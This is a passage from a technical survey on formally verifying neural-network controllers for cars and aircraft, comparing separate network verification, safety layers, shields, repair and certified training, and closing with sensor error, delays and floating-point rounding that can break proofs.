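A counterexample that depends on those 10 centimetres may not be real. Mosaic therefore finds the whole region of inputs around the counterexample in which no neuron switches between active and inactive. The network is linear in that region, so an exact solver can check the original curved condition with only the network's few inputs as unknowns. This makes Mosaic sound and complete for ReLU networks and polynomial conditions. Dividing the inputs first also avoids much repeated work. For the aircraft problem below, a straightforward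 rewriting of the condition could produce up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

### Results for cruise control and aircraft

In the cruise-control test, a network sets the acceleration of a car following another that drives at constant speed. Teuber and colleagues could prove a network safe or list all its counterexamples in 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the network's size and how closely the straight lines approximated the curves.

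The aircraft test was much harder. The networks belong to a proposed version of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Each network has six layers of 45 neurons and chooses among nine advisories. The last advisory the pilot received determines which network is used. The researchers took the invariant from an earlier proof about collision avoidance. They assumed that the other aircraft was flying level and left out the advisory that no action is needed.

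Two of the eight networks were safe, the ones used after the advisories not to climb and not to descend. Each proof took about 20 minutes. For the do-not-climb network, the straight lines produced false counterexamples that only Mosaic's exact check could rule out, so a verifier that is sound but not complete would not have settled whether that network was safe.

The other six networks were unsafe. Mosaic found the first counterexample within three minutes for the quickest network and after about 80 minutes for the slowest. The whole analysis took between about 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network, and the counterexamples filled between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions. In one case, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the network's new advisory is to descend at that rate. The two aircraft nearly collide six seconds later, although a different advisory would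 have avoided this. The researchers found counterexamples even for the two networks that had passed when they looked at aircraft that weren't flying level.

The researchers also trained a network to steer a Zeppelin in random wind. It performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail. They found this only through verification. They now regard the shortage of networks that are safe for unlimited time as the bottleneck for further case studies, which suggests that ordinary training rarely produces such networks.

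### A highway car that passed its tests

Prebet and colleagues applied VerSAILLE to a simulated highway car whose network chooses between braking, coasting and accelerating. KeYmaera X checked each part of the proof about the car itself in under two minutes, and the proof covers cars of any length, any speed limit and any reaction time. But neither of the two networks they trained passed verification.

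For the first network, the verifier took 3.6 hours and returned 14,917 counterexample regions. A counterexample is a state where the network takes an action after which the proof can no longer rule out a crash, though a crash doesn't necessarily follow. The researchers therefore ran the simulator from one state in each region. With ordinary traffic this produced 538 crashes, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. When the car in front braked as hard as it could, there were 3,593 crashes.

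The simulated traffic explains much of this. The other cars in the simulator rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond when one does. Its own car's brakes also always worked at full strength during training, although the specification allows them to be weaker. In 1,000 random drives behind a braking car, all from starting states inside the invariant, the network crashed 996 times. When a monitor checked its actions and braked if necessary, it never crashed.

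The researchers then changed the training so that other cars had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop at each step, and at least 80% of drives started inside the invariant. They also shrank the network to two layers of 16 neurons, since verification time can grow exponentially with size. This second network had no crashes in 1,000 drives behind a braking car. Verification took 1.9 hours and found 11,059 counterexample regions. Simulations starting from one state in each region produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car.

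A network can therefore pass a thousand tests and still have thousands of regions in which it behaves dangerously. The second network's lower count doesn't show that it was safer, because the number of regions depends on how the verifier divides the space, and the second check also included up to three more cars. Neither count measures how often a car would enter one of these regions.

Some of the crashes pointed to faults in the simulator instead. In 221 of the runs, the car crashed even with its brakes fully on, which the proof rules out. The simulator's time steps were too coarse, and these crashes disappeared with finer ones. The simulator's default "brake" command also didn't match the specification used in the proof. It lowered the car's target speed, but the new target could still be higher than the current speed, so the car could speed up. Prebet and colleagues switched to a setting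 that matched the specification before they trained their networks.

### Training a network that can pass

When verification fails, the obvious remedy is to add the counterexamples to the training data and train again. Flinkow and Monahan (2026), in *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees*, describe a cycle of this kind in which the property itself becomes part of the training error. A set of translation rules, called a differentiable logic, turns a logical condition into a number that measures how badly the network violates it. In DL2, one such logic, the condition a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b), and the joint condition "A and B" becomes the sum of the two numbers. For the cross-wind car this gives

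```
loss = max(0, k − 1.25) + max(0, −1.25 − k)        where k = u + 2x − y
```

If the readings are 1.25 and 0, an output of 0 gives k = 2.5 and a loss of 1.25, while an output of −2.5 gives no loss. During training, the program searches for readings with a high loss and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Vehicle can generate such a loss from the same specification it translates for Marabou, so the designer doesn't accidentally train for one property and verify another.

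Training of this kind does not itself guarantee the property. Daggitt and colleagues state this and call a guarantee an open problem. The loss can be zero at every pair of readings the program tried and positive somewhere in between. The search for bad readings can also fail, for a reason Flinkow and Monahan identify. If an output must be at most 5 and is currently 3, the loss max(0, 3 − 5) is zero and stays zero for slightly different inputs. The gradient is then zero too, so the search stops, even if a nearby input gives an output of 6.

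They propose replacing max(0, a − b) with a smooth function called softplus, ln(1 + e^(a−b)), which never reaches zero. For an output of 3 it gives about 0.13, and this grows as the output grows, so the search can keep moving towards the worst input. They tested the idea on a network that recognises the faces of a die in pictures. The network should never report two opposite faces, because no picture can show both. A verifier checked whether this held for every small change to each test picture. In the table, 4/255 means that each pixel's brightness may change by up to 4 levels out of 255.

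| Training method | Prediction accuracy | Verified, changes up to 4/255 | Verified, up to 8/255 | Verified, up to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.8% | 20.6% | 0% | 0% |
| DL2 | 82.6% | 51.5% | 16.2% | 1.5% |
| New logic | 78.9% | 100% | 100% | 91.2% |

The improvement is very large, though accuracy fell by about seven percentage points. Flinkow and Monahan describe the work as in progress, and the test seems to have been small, since the percentages of verified pictures are all multiples of 1/68. The verifier also checked only inputs near individual pictures, which is much easier than checking every state in an invariant.

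They also report figures from an earlier study of a gliding drone. When the drone is above and close to its planned path, moving fast and pitching down quickly, its network should make it pitch up. After ordinary training, the network never satisfied this condition. After training with DL2, it always did so in the basic test, and in 95% of cases when a search tried to provoke a violation. Training a network to satisfy a condition can therefore still leave exceptions. The network's prediction error also more than tripled with DL2, from 0.00036 to 0.00123.

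Certified training uses the verifier's bounds as the training error. Li and colleagues explain that α,β-CROWN computes its bounds with ordinary arithmetic, so training can adjust the weights to improve them. The training program divides the state space into regions, bounds the worst possible violation in each, and splits any region where it can't get the bound low enough. If the bounds eventually rule out a violation in every region, and the regions cover the whole space, the bounds amount to a proof, but training isn't guaranteed to reach that point.

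Certified training penalises networks that are hard to verify, even if they are safe. Before the split, the two-neuron car has a bound of 0.5, above the limit of 0.4, so certified training would change its weights although its behaviour is perfect. This can still be worthwhile because the resulting network can be faster to verify. Li and colleagues report that, for a small simulated drone, a verifier took a fifth as long on a network from certified training as on one trained on counterexamples.

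### Repairing the controller instead

Retraining changes the network everywhere, so fixing one fault may create another. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that changes the controller's actions only where the proof fails. It works for controllers that, unlike ordinary ReLU networks, divide the state space into finitely many cells and take a single action in each. Such a controller can still learn by gradient descent, but it ends up as a digital circuit, and replacing its action in one cell doesn't change its actions in the others.

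The difficulty is that an action may cause a crash long after it is taken. If the braking car, travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 41 metres, coasts for one step and then brakes fully, it will still hit the obstacle about 3.4 seconds later. Changing any of the last 30 actions would not prevent the crash.

ReachECO computes the reachable states step by step until some of them lead to an unsafe one. It then searches for a different action that avoids the unsafe state. If there is none, it goes back one step and searches for an action that leaves a safe action available in every state that could result. It continues backwards until it finds such an action or reaches the starting states. Several faults may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver finds one set of actions that fixes them all. The method then returns to the forward computation, because the changed actions may lead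 to new states.

Any repaired controller that ReachECO returns is provably safe for the time the analysis covered, or for unlimited time if the set of reachable states stopped growing. Kresse and colleagues also prove that the method always terminates, although it may return "unknown". In their cruise-control test, it repaired all five controllers and proved each safe for unlimited time. The table compares it with methods that retrain the controller. Some methods received the exact set of states from which a crash is avoidable, and the others received only a definition of a crash.

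| Method | Knows which states are avoidable crashes | Proved safe | Mean time (s) | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 | 8% |
| Retraining with the verifier BBReach | yes | yes | 25 | 97% |
| Retraining with Teuber and colleagues' verifier | yes | yes | 1,760 | 48% |
| ReachECO | no | yes | 19 | 13% |
| Retraining with STLGym | no | no | 47 | 41% |

The third and last rows are for ReLU networks, so their times aren't directly comparable with the others. Knowing the invariant greatly reduces the work, because ReachECO can then detect a fatal action at once instead of following it to the crash. The repair also raised the controllers' average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

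In a second test, a simulated car showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 drives, but verification found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO removed it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the danger was real or came from the imprecision of the analysis, but only the repaired car has been proved safe.

All their systems have few state variables, and they name larger systems as the main remaining challenge. They also tried an existing patching method on a ReLU network for cruise control. The patch changed only 1.2% of the actions, but the verifier couldn't read the patched network's form, so nobody could prove it safe.

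ReachECO's patch is fixed circuitry that detects certain states and corrects the action there. It does much the same job as a safety layer, but the designer derives it from a failed proof about one controller and has to derive it again after retraining.

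## What each approach proves and costs on the same task

A fair comparison keeps the plant, the invariant and the safe action sets the same and changes only how the designer ensures that every action is permitted. Compared this way, the two approaches are more similar than they seem, because a designer can always add a safety layer to a verified network.

### Wrapping a verified network

Let N be a network and L a safety layer or monitor, which takes the state s and a proposed action a and returns an action in Safe(s). Suppose a verifier has proved N safe, and L passes on any action that is already permitted. Then

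```
N(s) is in Safe(s)       for every s in Inv
L(s, a) = a              for every a in Safe(s)
so  L(s, N(s)) = N(s)    for every s in Inv
```

The wrapped controller chooses the same action as the bare network in every state of the invariant. Neither system ever leaves the invariant, so the two always behave identically. Any controller that passes verification can therefore be wrapped without changing its behavior, and networks that would fail verification can be wrapped too.

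Some layers change actions that are already permitted. The tanh formula changes almost every action. The clipping layer for the cross-wind car keeps a small margin, so for readings of 1.25 and 0 it would change a permitted −1.27 to −1.3. A monitor that tests the exact inequality leaves permitted actions unchanged, as does exact projection.

*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for classifiers, which rank a list of options and pick the top one. Its safety rules restrict the ranking. For example, "clear of conflict" must not come first if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The paper's correction layer reorders a forbidden ranking but keeps the network's first choice on top whenever some permitted ranking allows it. The layer therefore never turns a correct answer into a wrong one, provided the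 correct answer is permitted.

The wrapping argument assumes that the machine can compute Safe(s) at run time. A verifier can run for hours on the ground to check a complicated safety condition, but a layer has to evaluate the condition at every step. Leino and colleagues' main example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a 2-gigabyte table, and researchers proposed networks because many of these aircraft can't store a table that large. If the layer needed a table of similar size to look up the permitted actions, using a network would save no memory.

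The layer also has to be correct. If a programmer typed 2x − y rather than y − 2x in the cross-wind car's fallback, the car would steer at +2.5 instead of −2.5. A verified network would never trigger this line inside the invariant, but an unverified one could, and the car could then leave the road.

### Does the layer cost performance?

The wrapping argument shows that good wrapped controllers exist, but not that training will find them. For reinforcement learning, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, 2025) proves that if the filter is permissive enough, the best policy behind it earns as much long-run reward as the best safe policy. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, filtered training caused no safety violations, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered training.

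The theorem applies in the limit of unlimited training, so it gives no estimate of how long a real training run would take. It also requires the filter to stay in place after training. Training with a filter always in place does little to teach a network which actions are unsafe, so the network might well fail verification without the filter.

A verified network is under the same restriction as a shielded one when both use the same Safe(s). Mitsch's objection in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, that shielding restricts learning to options engineers have already verified, therefore applies to both. The objection is stronger against a very cautious Safe(s), or as an argument for tools that analyse the network and plant together and don't need a Safe(s).

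Leino and colleagues came closest to a direct experiment when they compared their layer with ART, which trains a network until a built-in analysis can prove it safe. They ran one test on the 45 ACAS Xu networks and another on a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide.

| Test | Method | Proved safe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Original networks | 9 of 45 networks | 100% |
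| Aircraft | ART | 45 of 45 | 94% |
| Aircraft | Layer | 45 of 45 | 100% |
| Vehicles | Original network | 328 of 500 rules | 99.9% |
| Vehicles | ART | 481 of 500 | 96.8% |
| Vehicles | Layer | 500 of 500 | 99.9% |

The aircraft test is biased in the layer's favor. The original training data isn't public, so the test counts an answer as correct if it matches the original network's. The original networks therefore score 100% by definition, and retraining can only lower the score. Also, none of the test points happened to require a different first choice for safety. The vehicle test is better evidence. In that test, ART lost about three percentage points of accuracy and still left 19 rules unproved.

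Both tests cover only the network's answers, without a plant or an invariant, so they are relevant only to premise 1. No published experiment seems to have compared a safety layer with a separately verified network on the same machine, with the same Safe(s) and training budget. Claims about which approach gives the better controller therefore rely on theorems and on indirect evidence such as these tests.

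### Retraining and unexpected readings

The layer's proof still holds after the network is retrained, but a verifier has to check the new network from scratch. That can take hours, as it did for most of the aircraft networks Teuber and colleagues studied, and the new network may fail the check even if the old one passed.

The layer also applies to every reading. Daggitt and colleagues proved their network's property only for readings between −3.25 and 3.25, which is enough as long as the wind and the sensor keep to their limits. Suppose the car is at position 2, would be at 1.9 after the next step in steady wind, and then meets a gust that shifts the wind by 2, twice the assumed maximum. The car ends up at 3.9, almost a full unit off the road. With a perfect sensor the readings are now 3.9 and 2, and the layer forces the output to within 1.2 of

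```
2 − 2 × 3.9 = −5.8
```

This brings the car back to within 2.2 units of the centre line at the next step, if the wind again stays within its assumed limits. The verified network's proof does not cover a reading of 3.9, so the network might return 0, which would leave the car between 4.8 and 6.8 units from the centre line one step later.

This recovery depends on the plant. The cross-wind car has unlimited steering, so its safety inequality still directs it back toward the road after it has left it. But if the braking car is doing 20 m/s with 30 metres left, Safe(s) is empty, and the best a layer can do is brake fully and report the problem. The layer built by Leino and colleagues does report it, by returning a special "no answer" value exactly when no output satisfies the rules.

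### What verification can establish and a layer can't

A layer examines one state at a time, so it can't enforce a property that relates two inputs. Imagine a cross-wind controller that steers to one end of the permitted interval if the third decimal of the reading is even and to the other end if it is odd. Every action is permitted, yet the steering jumps by 2.4 when the reading changes by a thousandth. To exclude this, the designer could require, for any two current readings x and x*,

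```
|x − x*| ≤ 0.01   ⇒   |N(x, y) − N(x*, y)| ≤ 0.1
```

A verifier can check a rule that compares two inputs by analysing two copies of the network side by side. A layer can't enforce such a rule because it receives only one of the inputs. It can enforce some robustness rules, including all 500 in the vehicle test. Each of these specifies an input in advance and requires the same answer for everything close to it, so the layer only has to check whether the current input is close to one of the specified inputs.

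Separate verification is also useful when nobody has found an invariant. Without one there is no Safe(s) to put in a type, but a closed-loop tool can still prove that a particular network controlling a particular plant causes no collision for the next few seconds. That may be enough for a short manoeuvre that ends with the machine at rest.

For some plants no invariant exists. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, use the example of a slippery floor with a pit in the middle. A step goes in the intended direction 70% of the time and in each of the other three directions 10% of the time. From anywhere short of the goal, a series of slips can end in the pit, so no action is certain to be safe and Safe(s) is always empty.

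Katz and colleagues instead compute an upper bound on the probability of falling in. They divide the floor into cells, and a verifier determines which actions the network might take somewhere in each cell. The method assumes the worst of these actions and the worst landing place, then works out the risk of each cell from the risks of the cells it can lead to. If the intended step leads to a cell with a risk of 2%, and the slips lead to the pit and to cells with risks of 10% and 5%, the risk is

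```
0.7 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.129
```

They applied the method to collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, where the other pilot's behaviour is similarly uncertain.

A layer can hide how badly a network has learned a rule. Leino and colleagues tested their layer on a network that sorts pictures into 100 kinds of object, which form 20 groups of five. The rule was that the five top-ranked kinds must all belong to one group. The original network broke the rule on about 98% of inputs, but with the layer added it never did. A user would see only perfect compliance and would not know that the network had barely learned the rule. The designer can log the layer's corrections, but the log covers only situations that have already occurred, whereas a verifier searches all situations.

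### Run time and the trusted base

A verified network runs at its normal speed, while a layer adds time that depends on how complicated Safe(s) is. For the cross-wind car, the layer only does a few additions and comparisons. Leino and colleagues measured an added 0.26 milliseconds per decision for the aircraft networks and 0.82 for a picture network with 24 million parameters. The added time doesn't grow with the size of the network, and for a machine that decides ten times per second, 0.82 milliseconds is less than 1% of the time available. But these are averages on a desktop graphics card. Ordering rules can be very slow to solve in the worst case, and a machine that must act on time needs a limit on how long the slowest decision can take.

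The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but isn't proved. Both approaches rely on a theorem prover for the proof about the plant. With a layer, the designer must also trust the typechecker, the compiler and the hardware that runs the layer. The software that runs the network can contain bugs as long as it delivers a finite number on time, because the layer corrects any such number.

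With separate verification, the designer has to trust that software completely, because the proof is about the exact function the network computes. The designer also has to trust the verifier, which is a much larger program than a layer of a few lines. Mitsch makes the same complaint about closed-loop tools.

The connection between the two halves of the proof can also be a weak point. Daggitt and colleagues point out that Teuber and colleagues joined the verifier's result to the proof about the plant by hand, on paper. Their tool, Vehicle, now makes this connection in four theorem provers (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra), and they proved the cross-wind car safe in each. A bug in one prover is therefore unlikely to have produced a false result about the plant. All four proofs still take the network's half from Vehicle, so they are not four independent checks of the network.

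The approaches also fail differently. When verification fails, the network never goes into service, and the manufacturer bears the consequences. Verification failed for six of Teuber and colleagues' eight aircraft networks and for both highway networks in the previous section. When a network behind a layer is bad, the machine goes into service anyway, and its users put up with the corrections. If a layer overrides 10% of the decisions of a car that decides ten times per second, it intervenes once a second on average. Leino and colleagues argue that stopping the computation with an error message isn't acceptable for an unmanned aircraft already in flight, so the system has to correct the output and carry on.

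### Shielding only where the proof fails

The wrapping argument also works for part of the state space. Where a verifier has proved the network safe, the shield would change nothing, so the designer can switch it off. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) built a hybrid on this idea in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks and chose the five best for each. On Particle World, where an agent moves around a flat area with obstacles, the five had no collisions in 100 random trials, but the verifier Marabou found inputs for which each of them would hit a wall. They report that none of the hundreds of agents they analysed formally was safe on every input, so requiring full verification would have ruled out all of them.

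A complete shield prevented all collisions and overrode between 5% and 11% of actions, but made the computation more than 30 times slower. The hybrid method splits the input space into regions and tests samples from each to guess which are safe. Marabou then checks the guesses, and the method marks any region that fails as unsafe. This left about 60,000 unsafe regions on average, too many to search at every step, so the method merges them into fewer, larger regions. The merged regions include some safe states, which wastes a little time but doesn't affect safety.

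| Task | Computing time, shield always on | Computing time, hybrid | Steps with shield on in hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31–40 times | 13–22 times | 29–45% |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4–4.8 times | 1.5–3.6 times | 1–62% |

The times are relative to the same agent without a shield. They are high partly because Corsi and colleagues gave each shield 1,000 rules to enforce. For Mapless Navigation, a robot task, they skipped the check with Marabou to save time, so the lower figures in that row come with only a probabilistic guarantee.

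The hybrid loses some of a layer's advantages. Its map of safe regions is valid for only one set of weights, so the designer has to repeat the verification after retraining. Verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per agent on a computing cluster. The trusted base also grows to include the verifier and the merging code. The hybrid is sensible when the shield takes a lot of computation, but not for the cross-wind car, where testing the inequality is quicker than looking up a region.

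A designer with computing time to spare can verify the network and keep the layer on everywhere. The layer should then never intervene inside the invariant. If it does, something the designer trusted is wrong, such as the verifier or the software that runs the network.

### Verification-driven reinforcement learning

Mitsch proposes using the same safety condition at every stage of development. A theorem prover first establishes which actions are safe, and ModelPlex turns the result into a monitor. The monitor's condition then forms part of the reward during training, and a verifier checks the trained network against it. The monitor guards any regions where counterexamples remain.

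To be used in the reward, the monitor has to return a number instead of yes or no. This number, the safety margin, measures how far an action is from being forbidden. For the braking car, it could be the actual gap minus the gap the action requires. At 20 m/s with a gap of 41 metres, coasting requires 42 metres and has a margin of −1, while braking at 3 m/s² requires about 40.8 metres and has a margin of +0.2. The network is therefore penalised as soon as it chooses to coast. If training penalised only crashes, the penalty would come more than three seconds and 30 decisions later, and training would have to identify which decision caused the crash.

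The margin needs careful scaling because a car can keep a large margin by never moving. Mitsch suggests adding a reward for progress, taken from a separate proof that the machine can reach its goal.

The proposal is a sketch without experimental results. In the previous section, better training ended the highway car's crashes in tests behind a braking car but still left thousands of regions with counterexamples. This suggests that training with the safety margin will probably make the monitor act less often but not make it unnecessary.

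Mitsch also suggests that engineers could record the margins in simulation and compare them with those on the real machine. If the real margins are consistently smaller, the machine may be operating in conditions that the training and the proof did not allow for.

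## Sensors, arithmetic and physics outside the proof

Premise 4 requires the running system to match the formal one. It never matches exactly, because sensors have errors, computers round numbers and tyres slip. With either approach, the designer therefore has to include limits on these differences in the proof and make sure the machine stays within them.

### The cross-wind car's error budget

The proof for the cross-wind car divides half the road's width, 3 units, between the wind, the sensor and the controller. The same proof works with other numbers. Let e be the largest sensor error, d the largest wind shift, and k the greatest distance allowed between the controller's output and the centre of the permitted interval. The car stays on the road if

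```
k + 3e + d ≤ 3
```

The published values give 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3, which is exactly the limit. If the largest sensor error rises to 0.30, the sum is 3.15 and the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the car starts on the centre line in still air, and the sensor reads 0.3 after the first step and −0.3 after the second, although the car hasn't moved. The controller returns 0 the first time and 2.14 the second. Both outputs are permitted, the second because 2.14 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 1.24, which is below 1.25. A gust of 1 then takes the car to 2.14 + 1 = 3.14, off the road.

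If the designer narrows k to 0.5, the car tolerates a sensor error of 0.5, twice the published limit, but the controller has less freedom. For readings of 1.25 and 0, it can choose only values from −3 to −2, instead of from −3.75 to −1.25. A verified network would also need a new proof, because readings could now reach 3.5 and the verifier checked them only up to 3.25.

A controller may use only part of the interval its type allows. One that happens to stay within 0.5 of the centre tolerates the larger sensor error even if its type allows 1.25. But if training rewards the network for steering as little as possible, it learns to return a value just below −1.25 for readings of 1.25 and 0. That value is at the edge of the interval and leaves almost no margin. Both controllers have the same type, so a designer who wants to keep the margin has to declare the narrower type or, for a network without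 a layer, rerun the verifier with smaller values of k to find how much of the interval it uses.

### Actions that are safe only for the estimated state

A controller receives only an estimate of the true state. Suppose the braking car is travelling at 20 m/s and needs a gap of at least 42 metres to coast safely for one step. The sensor reports 42.5 metres, but the true gap is 41.5. The controller coasts, and this action has the declared type for the reported state. One step later the gap is 39.5 metres and a crash is unavoidable.

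The type should instead contain only actions that are safe in every state the reading could have come from:

```
SafeEst(r) = { a : a is in Safe(s) for every s in Inv that could produce the reading r }
```

If the sensors can be wrong by up to 1 metre in distance and 0.5 m/s in speed, a car measured at 20 m/s may be travelling at 20.5 m/s and need 42 metres to stop. It therefore has to brake fully once the measured gap falls to 43 metres, 3 metres earlier than with perfect sensors. The cross-wind car's type already works this way, because its condition uses sensor readings and the proof allows for their errors.

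This makes premise 3 harder to satisfy, since one action now has to work for all the possible states. Full braking meets this requirement for the braking car. But suppose a car is going too fast to stop, and its sensor reading is consistent with a pedestrian ahead being on either the left or the right. The car could swerve safely in each case, but no single action is safe in both, so SafeEst is empty and the car needs a better sensor or a lower speed.

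### Cameras and perception contracts

The designer can often find an error limit for a simple distance sensor by measurement. This is harder for a camera, because a second network usually estimates the car's position from the image, and that network's errors depend on the light, the weather and everything else in view.

Network verifiers typically limit how much each pixel may change, but real changes to an image rarely fit that model. Turning the camera by one degree may change nearly every pixel, yet a single number describes the turn. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) therefore models the image as a geometric function of the state, so the verifier can bound the images each set of states could produce.

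Another option is a perception contract, which specifies for every state s a set M(s) of estimates that the vision system may return. The safety argument then has two halves:

```
in every state s and all relevant conditions, the vision system's estimate is in M(s)
if every estimate is in M(s), the system never leaves Inv
```

The second half is an ordinary proof about the plant and the controller, while the first is usually checked by testing. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes contracts for lane keeping and automated landing. The vision system was too complex to analyse, so researchers checked the first half of each contract on recorded inputs and outputs. The resulting lane-keeping theorem is rigorous, but whether it applies in fog depends on whether the recorded data included fog.

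*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) responds by adding a second check in the environment where the system will operate. The guarantee becomes probabilistic at both stages. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera in the proof with a surrogate, a model that generates observations from the state and some random numbers. A verifier can then bound the surrogate, the controller and the plant together. The proof covers every observation the surrogate can generate, but no real image outside that set.

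### Treating perception errors as an opponent

Once the designer has an error limit, they can work out the worst that errors within it could do. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, treat the errors as chosen by an opponent who wants the system to fail. They combine the sensor, estimator, controller and plant into one system whose only remaining inputs are disturbances and perception errors. They then compute a function V(s, t), which measures how close to failure the opponent can bring the system if it is in state s at time t. If V is positive, the system is safe until the end of the period analysed. The computation works backwards from the end of that period on a grid of states, using a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which relates V at one moment to V a moment earlier.

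In one test, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centre line. A network estimates the aircraft's offset and heading from a wing camera, and a short formula turns these estimates into a steering command. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated images. Using error limits that covered 99.68% of them, they proved the aircraft safe for 20 seconds, but when the limits covered 99.7%, the worst errors could push it off the runway. Adjusting two numbers in the steering formula made it safe again.

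At ten images per second, the aircraft would process 200 images in 20 seconds. Even if 99.68% of images have errors within the limit, an average of 0.6 of those 200 would exceed it. A single such image would probably do no harm, because the proof assumes the worst errors within the limit throughout, but the theorem doesn't cover a run that contains one. The figures also come from simulated images, and real ones may be harder.

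In the other test, a lunar rover estimates its position from camera images, and in the dark its possible error grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction. Headlights reset the error to zero but use a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues computed how long the lights could safely stay off in each state, both for a conventional controller and for a network trained to imitate it. The network needed the lights slightly earlier. For the conventional controller, they also simulated 10,000 random runs from every state on the grid, but these missed many of the states the method had identified as unsafe, because random errors seldom combine in the worst way.

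The method is also more precise than tools that follow simple shapes forward in time. On a simplified rover problem, the region that the established tool NNV marked as possibly unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the one this method marked. However, the method needs a large grid, which already has a million cells for the rover's three state variables. The guarantees cover only the chosen period, which was 20 seconds for the aircraft and at most 5 seconds for the rover.

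### Weak brakes and late steering

Errors in the model of the plant can break the guarantee even with perfect sensors. The braking car's invariant is based on a deceleration of 5 m/s², but on a wet road the brakes may provide only 4 m/s². Starting at 20 m/s with a gap of 40 metres, the car then hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, even though the controller commands full braking at every step. Shoukry's project summary, *CAREER*, lists such mismatches as a reason verified systems fail and proposes "blame analysis" to trace the cause afterwards.

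The designer can make the invariant robust by using 4 m/s² in the proof. The car then keeps a gap of at least 50 metres instead of 40 at this speed, even on dry days. Other cars may pull into the larger gap, which would put the car outside its invariant.

Delays can be worse. Suppose the cross-wind car's steering responds one step late, but its sensor is perfect and its controller always returns the exact centre of the permitted interval. The wind rises by 1 at the first step and then holds steady.

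| Step | Position, no delay | Position, steering one step late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 |
| 5 | 0 | −7 |

Every output was permitted for the readings at the time, but the car had moved before the steering responded. Each late correction caused a bigger error, and at step 5 the car was far off the road.

Narrowing the type can't help, because the controller is already at the centre. A formula that took the delay into account would not be enough either, because the wind can shift twice before a correction takes effect. The first shift moves the car in both steps and the second in one, so they can push it 2 + 1 = 3 units, the full half-width of the road, which leaves no margin for sensor error. Delay matters much less for the braking car, where 0.1 seconds at 20 m/s adds only 2 metres to the gap it needs.

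### Monitors that test the model

A monitor can test the physical model as well as the controller's actions. For the cross-wind car, it can use the two latest readings x and y and the output u to predict the next reading. In steady wind and with a perfect sensor, the next reading would be exactly u + 2x − y. The wind can change it by 1, and three sensor errors, one of which counts twice, can change it by another 4 × 0.25 = 1. So if the model is right,

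```
|next reading − (u + 2x − y)| ≤ 2
```

If a reading breaks this inequality, at least one assumption in the proof is false, but a false assumption doesn't always produce such a reading. In the earlier example with sensor errors of 0.3, the second reading is −0.3 and its predicted value is 0.6, a difference of 0.9. If the sensor is accurate at the third step, it reads 3.14 and the predicted value is 1.24, a difference of 1.9. The monitor raises no alarm at either reading, even though the car leaves the road.

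In the example with late steering, the alarm comes at step 4, when the car is at the edge of the road. This is too late, because the correction for the next step has already been set. A lower threshold would give earlier warnings but also false alarms in ordinary gusts.

The proof that the fallback controller is safe normally uses the same model that the monitor's alarm has just shown to be wrong. Slowing down after an alarm may still be sensible, but the designer can't claim that it is proved safe.

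### Rounding errors

Proofs about controllers usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so the tanh layer for the cross-wind car can return a forbidden endpoint. This happens once the network's raw output exceeds about 9 in single precision, the usual format for networks, or about 19 in double precision. The strict inequality then fails in the running code, although the proof over the real numbers is correct.

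Rounding is a minor problem for this car because the layer does only a few operations on small numbers. In single precision, the errors add up to about a millionth, which the earlier formula's margin of 0.05 easily covers.

A verifier's result depends on all of a network's thousands or millions of operations. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified program that certifies that no small change to an image will alter a network's answer. The program used exact arithmetic, but Murray found false certificates for all three networks tested because the networks ran with rounded numbers. For ordinary networks, the false certificates covered changes of about a millionth or less, and a search at the usual sizes of change found none.

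That is reassuring unless somebody tampers with the network. Adding a million to a number and then subtracting a million has no effect in exact arithmetic, but in single precision 1,000,000 + 0.3 − 1,000,000 gives 0.3125. Murray built steps like this into a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its accuracy and certificates barely changed, but at least 24 of the 9,549 certificates were now false. For a network that classifies small colour photographs, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false.

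Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, found the same weakness in verifiers more generally. A network's output can depend on the number format and the order of additions, which may differ between a CPU and a GPU. They built networks that behave well under some of these conditions and badly under others, and every verifier they tested missed at least some of the bad behaviour. They conclude that verification must account for the hardware and software that will run the network.

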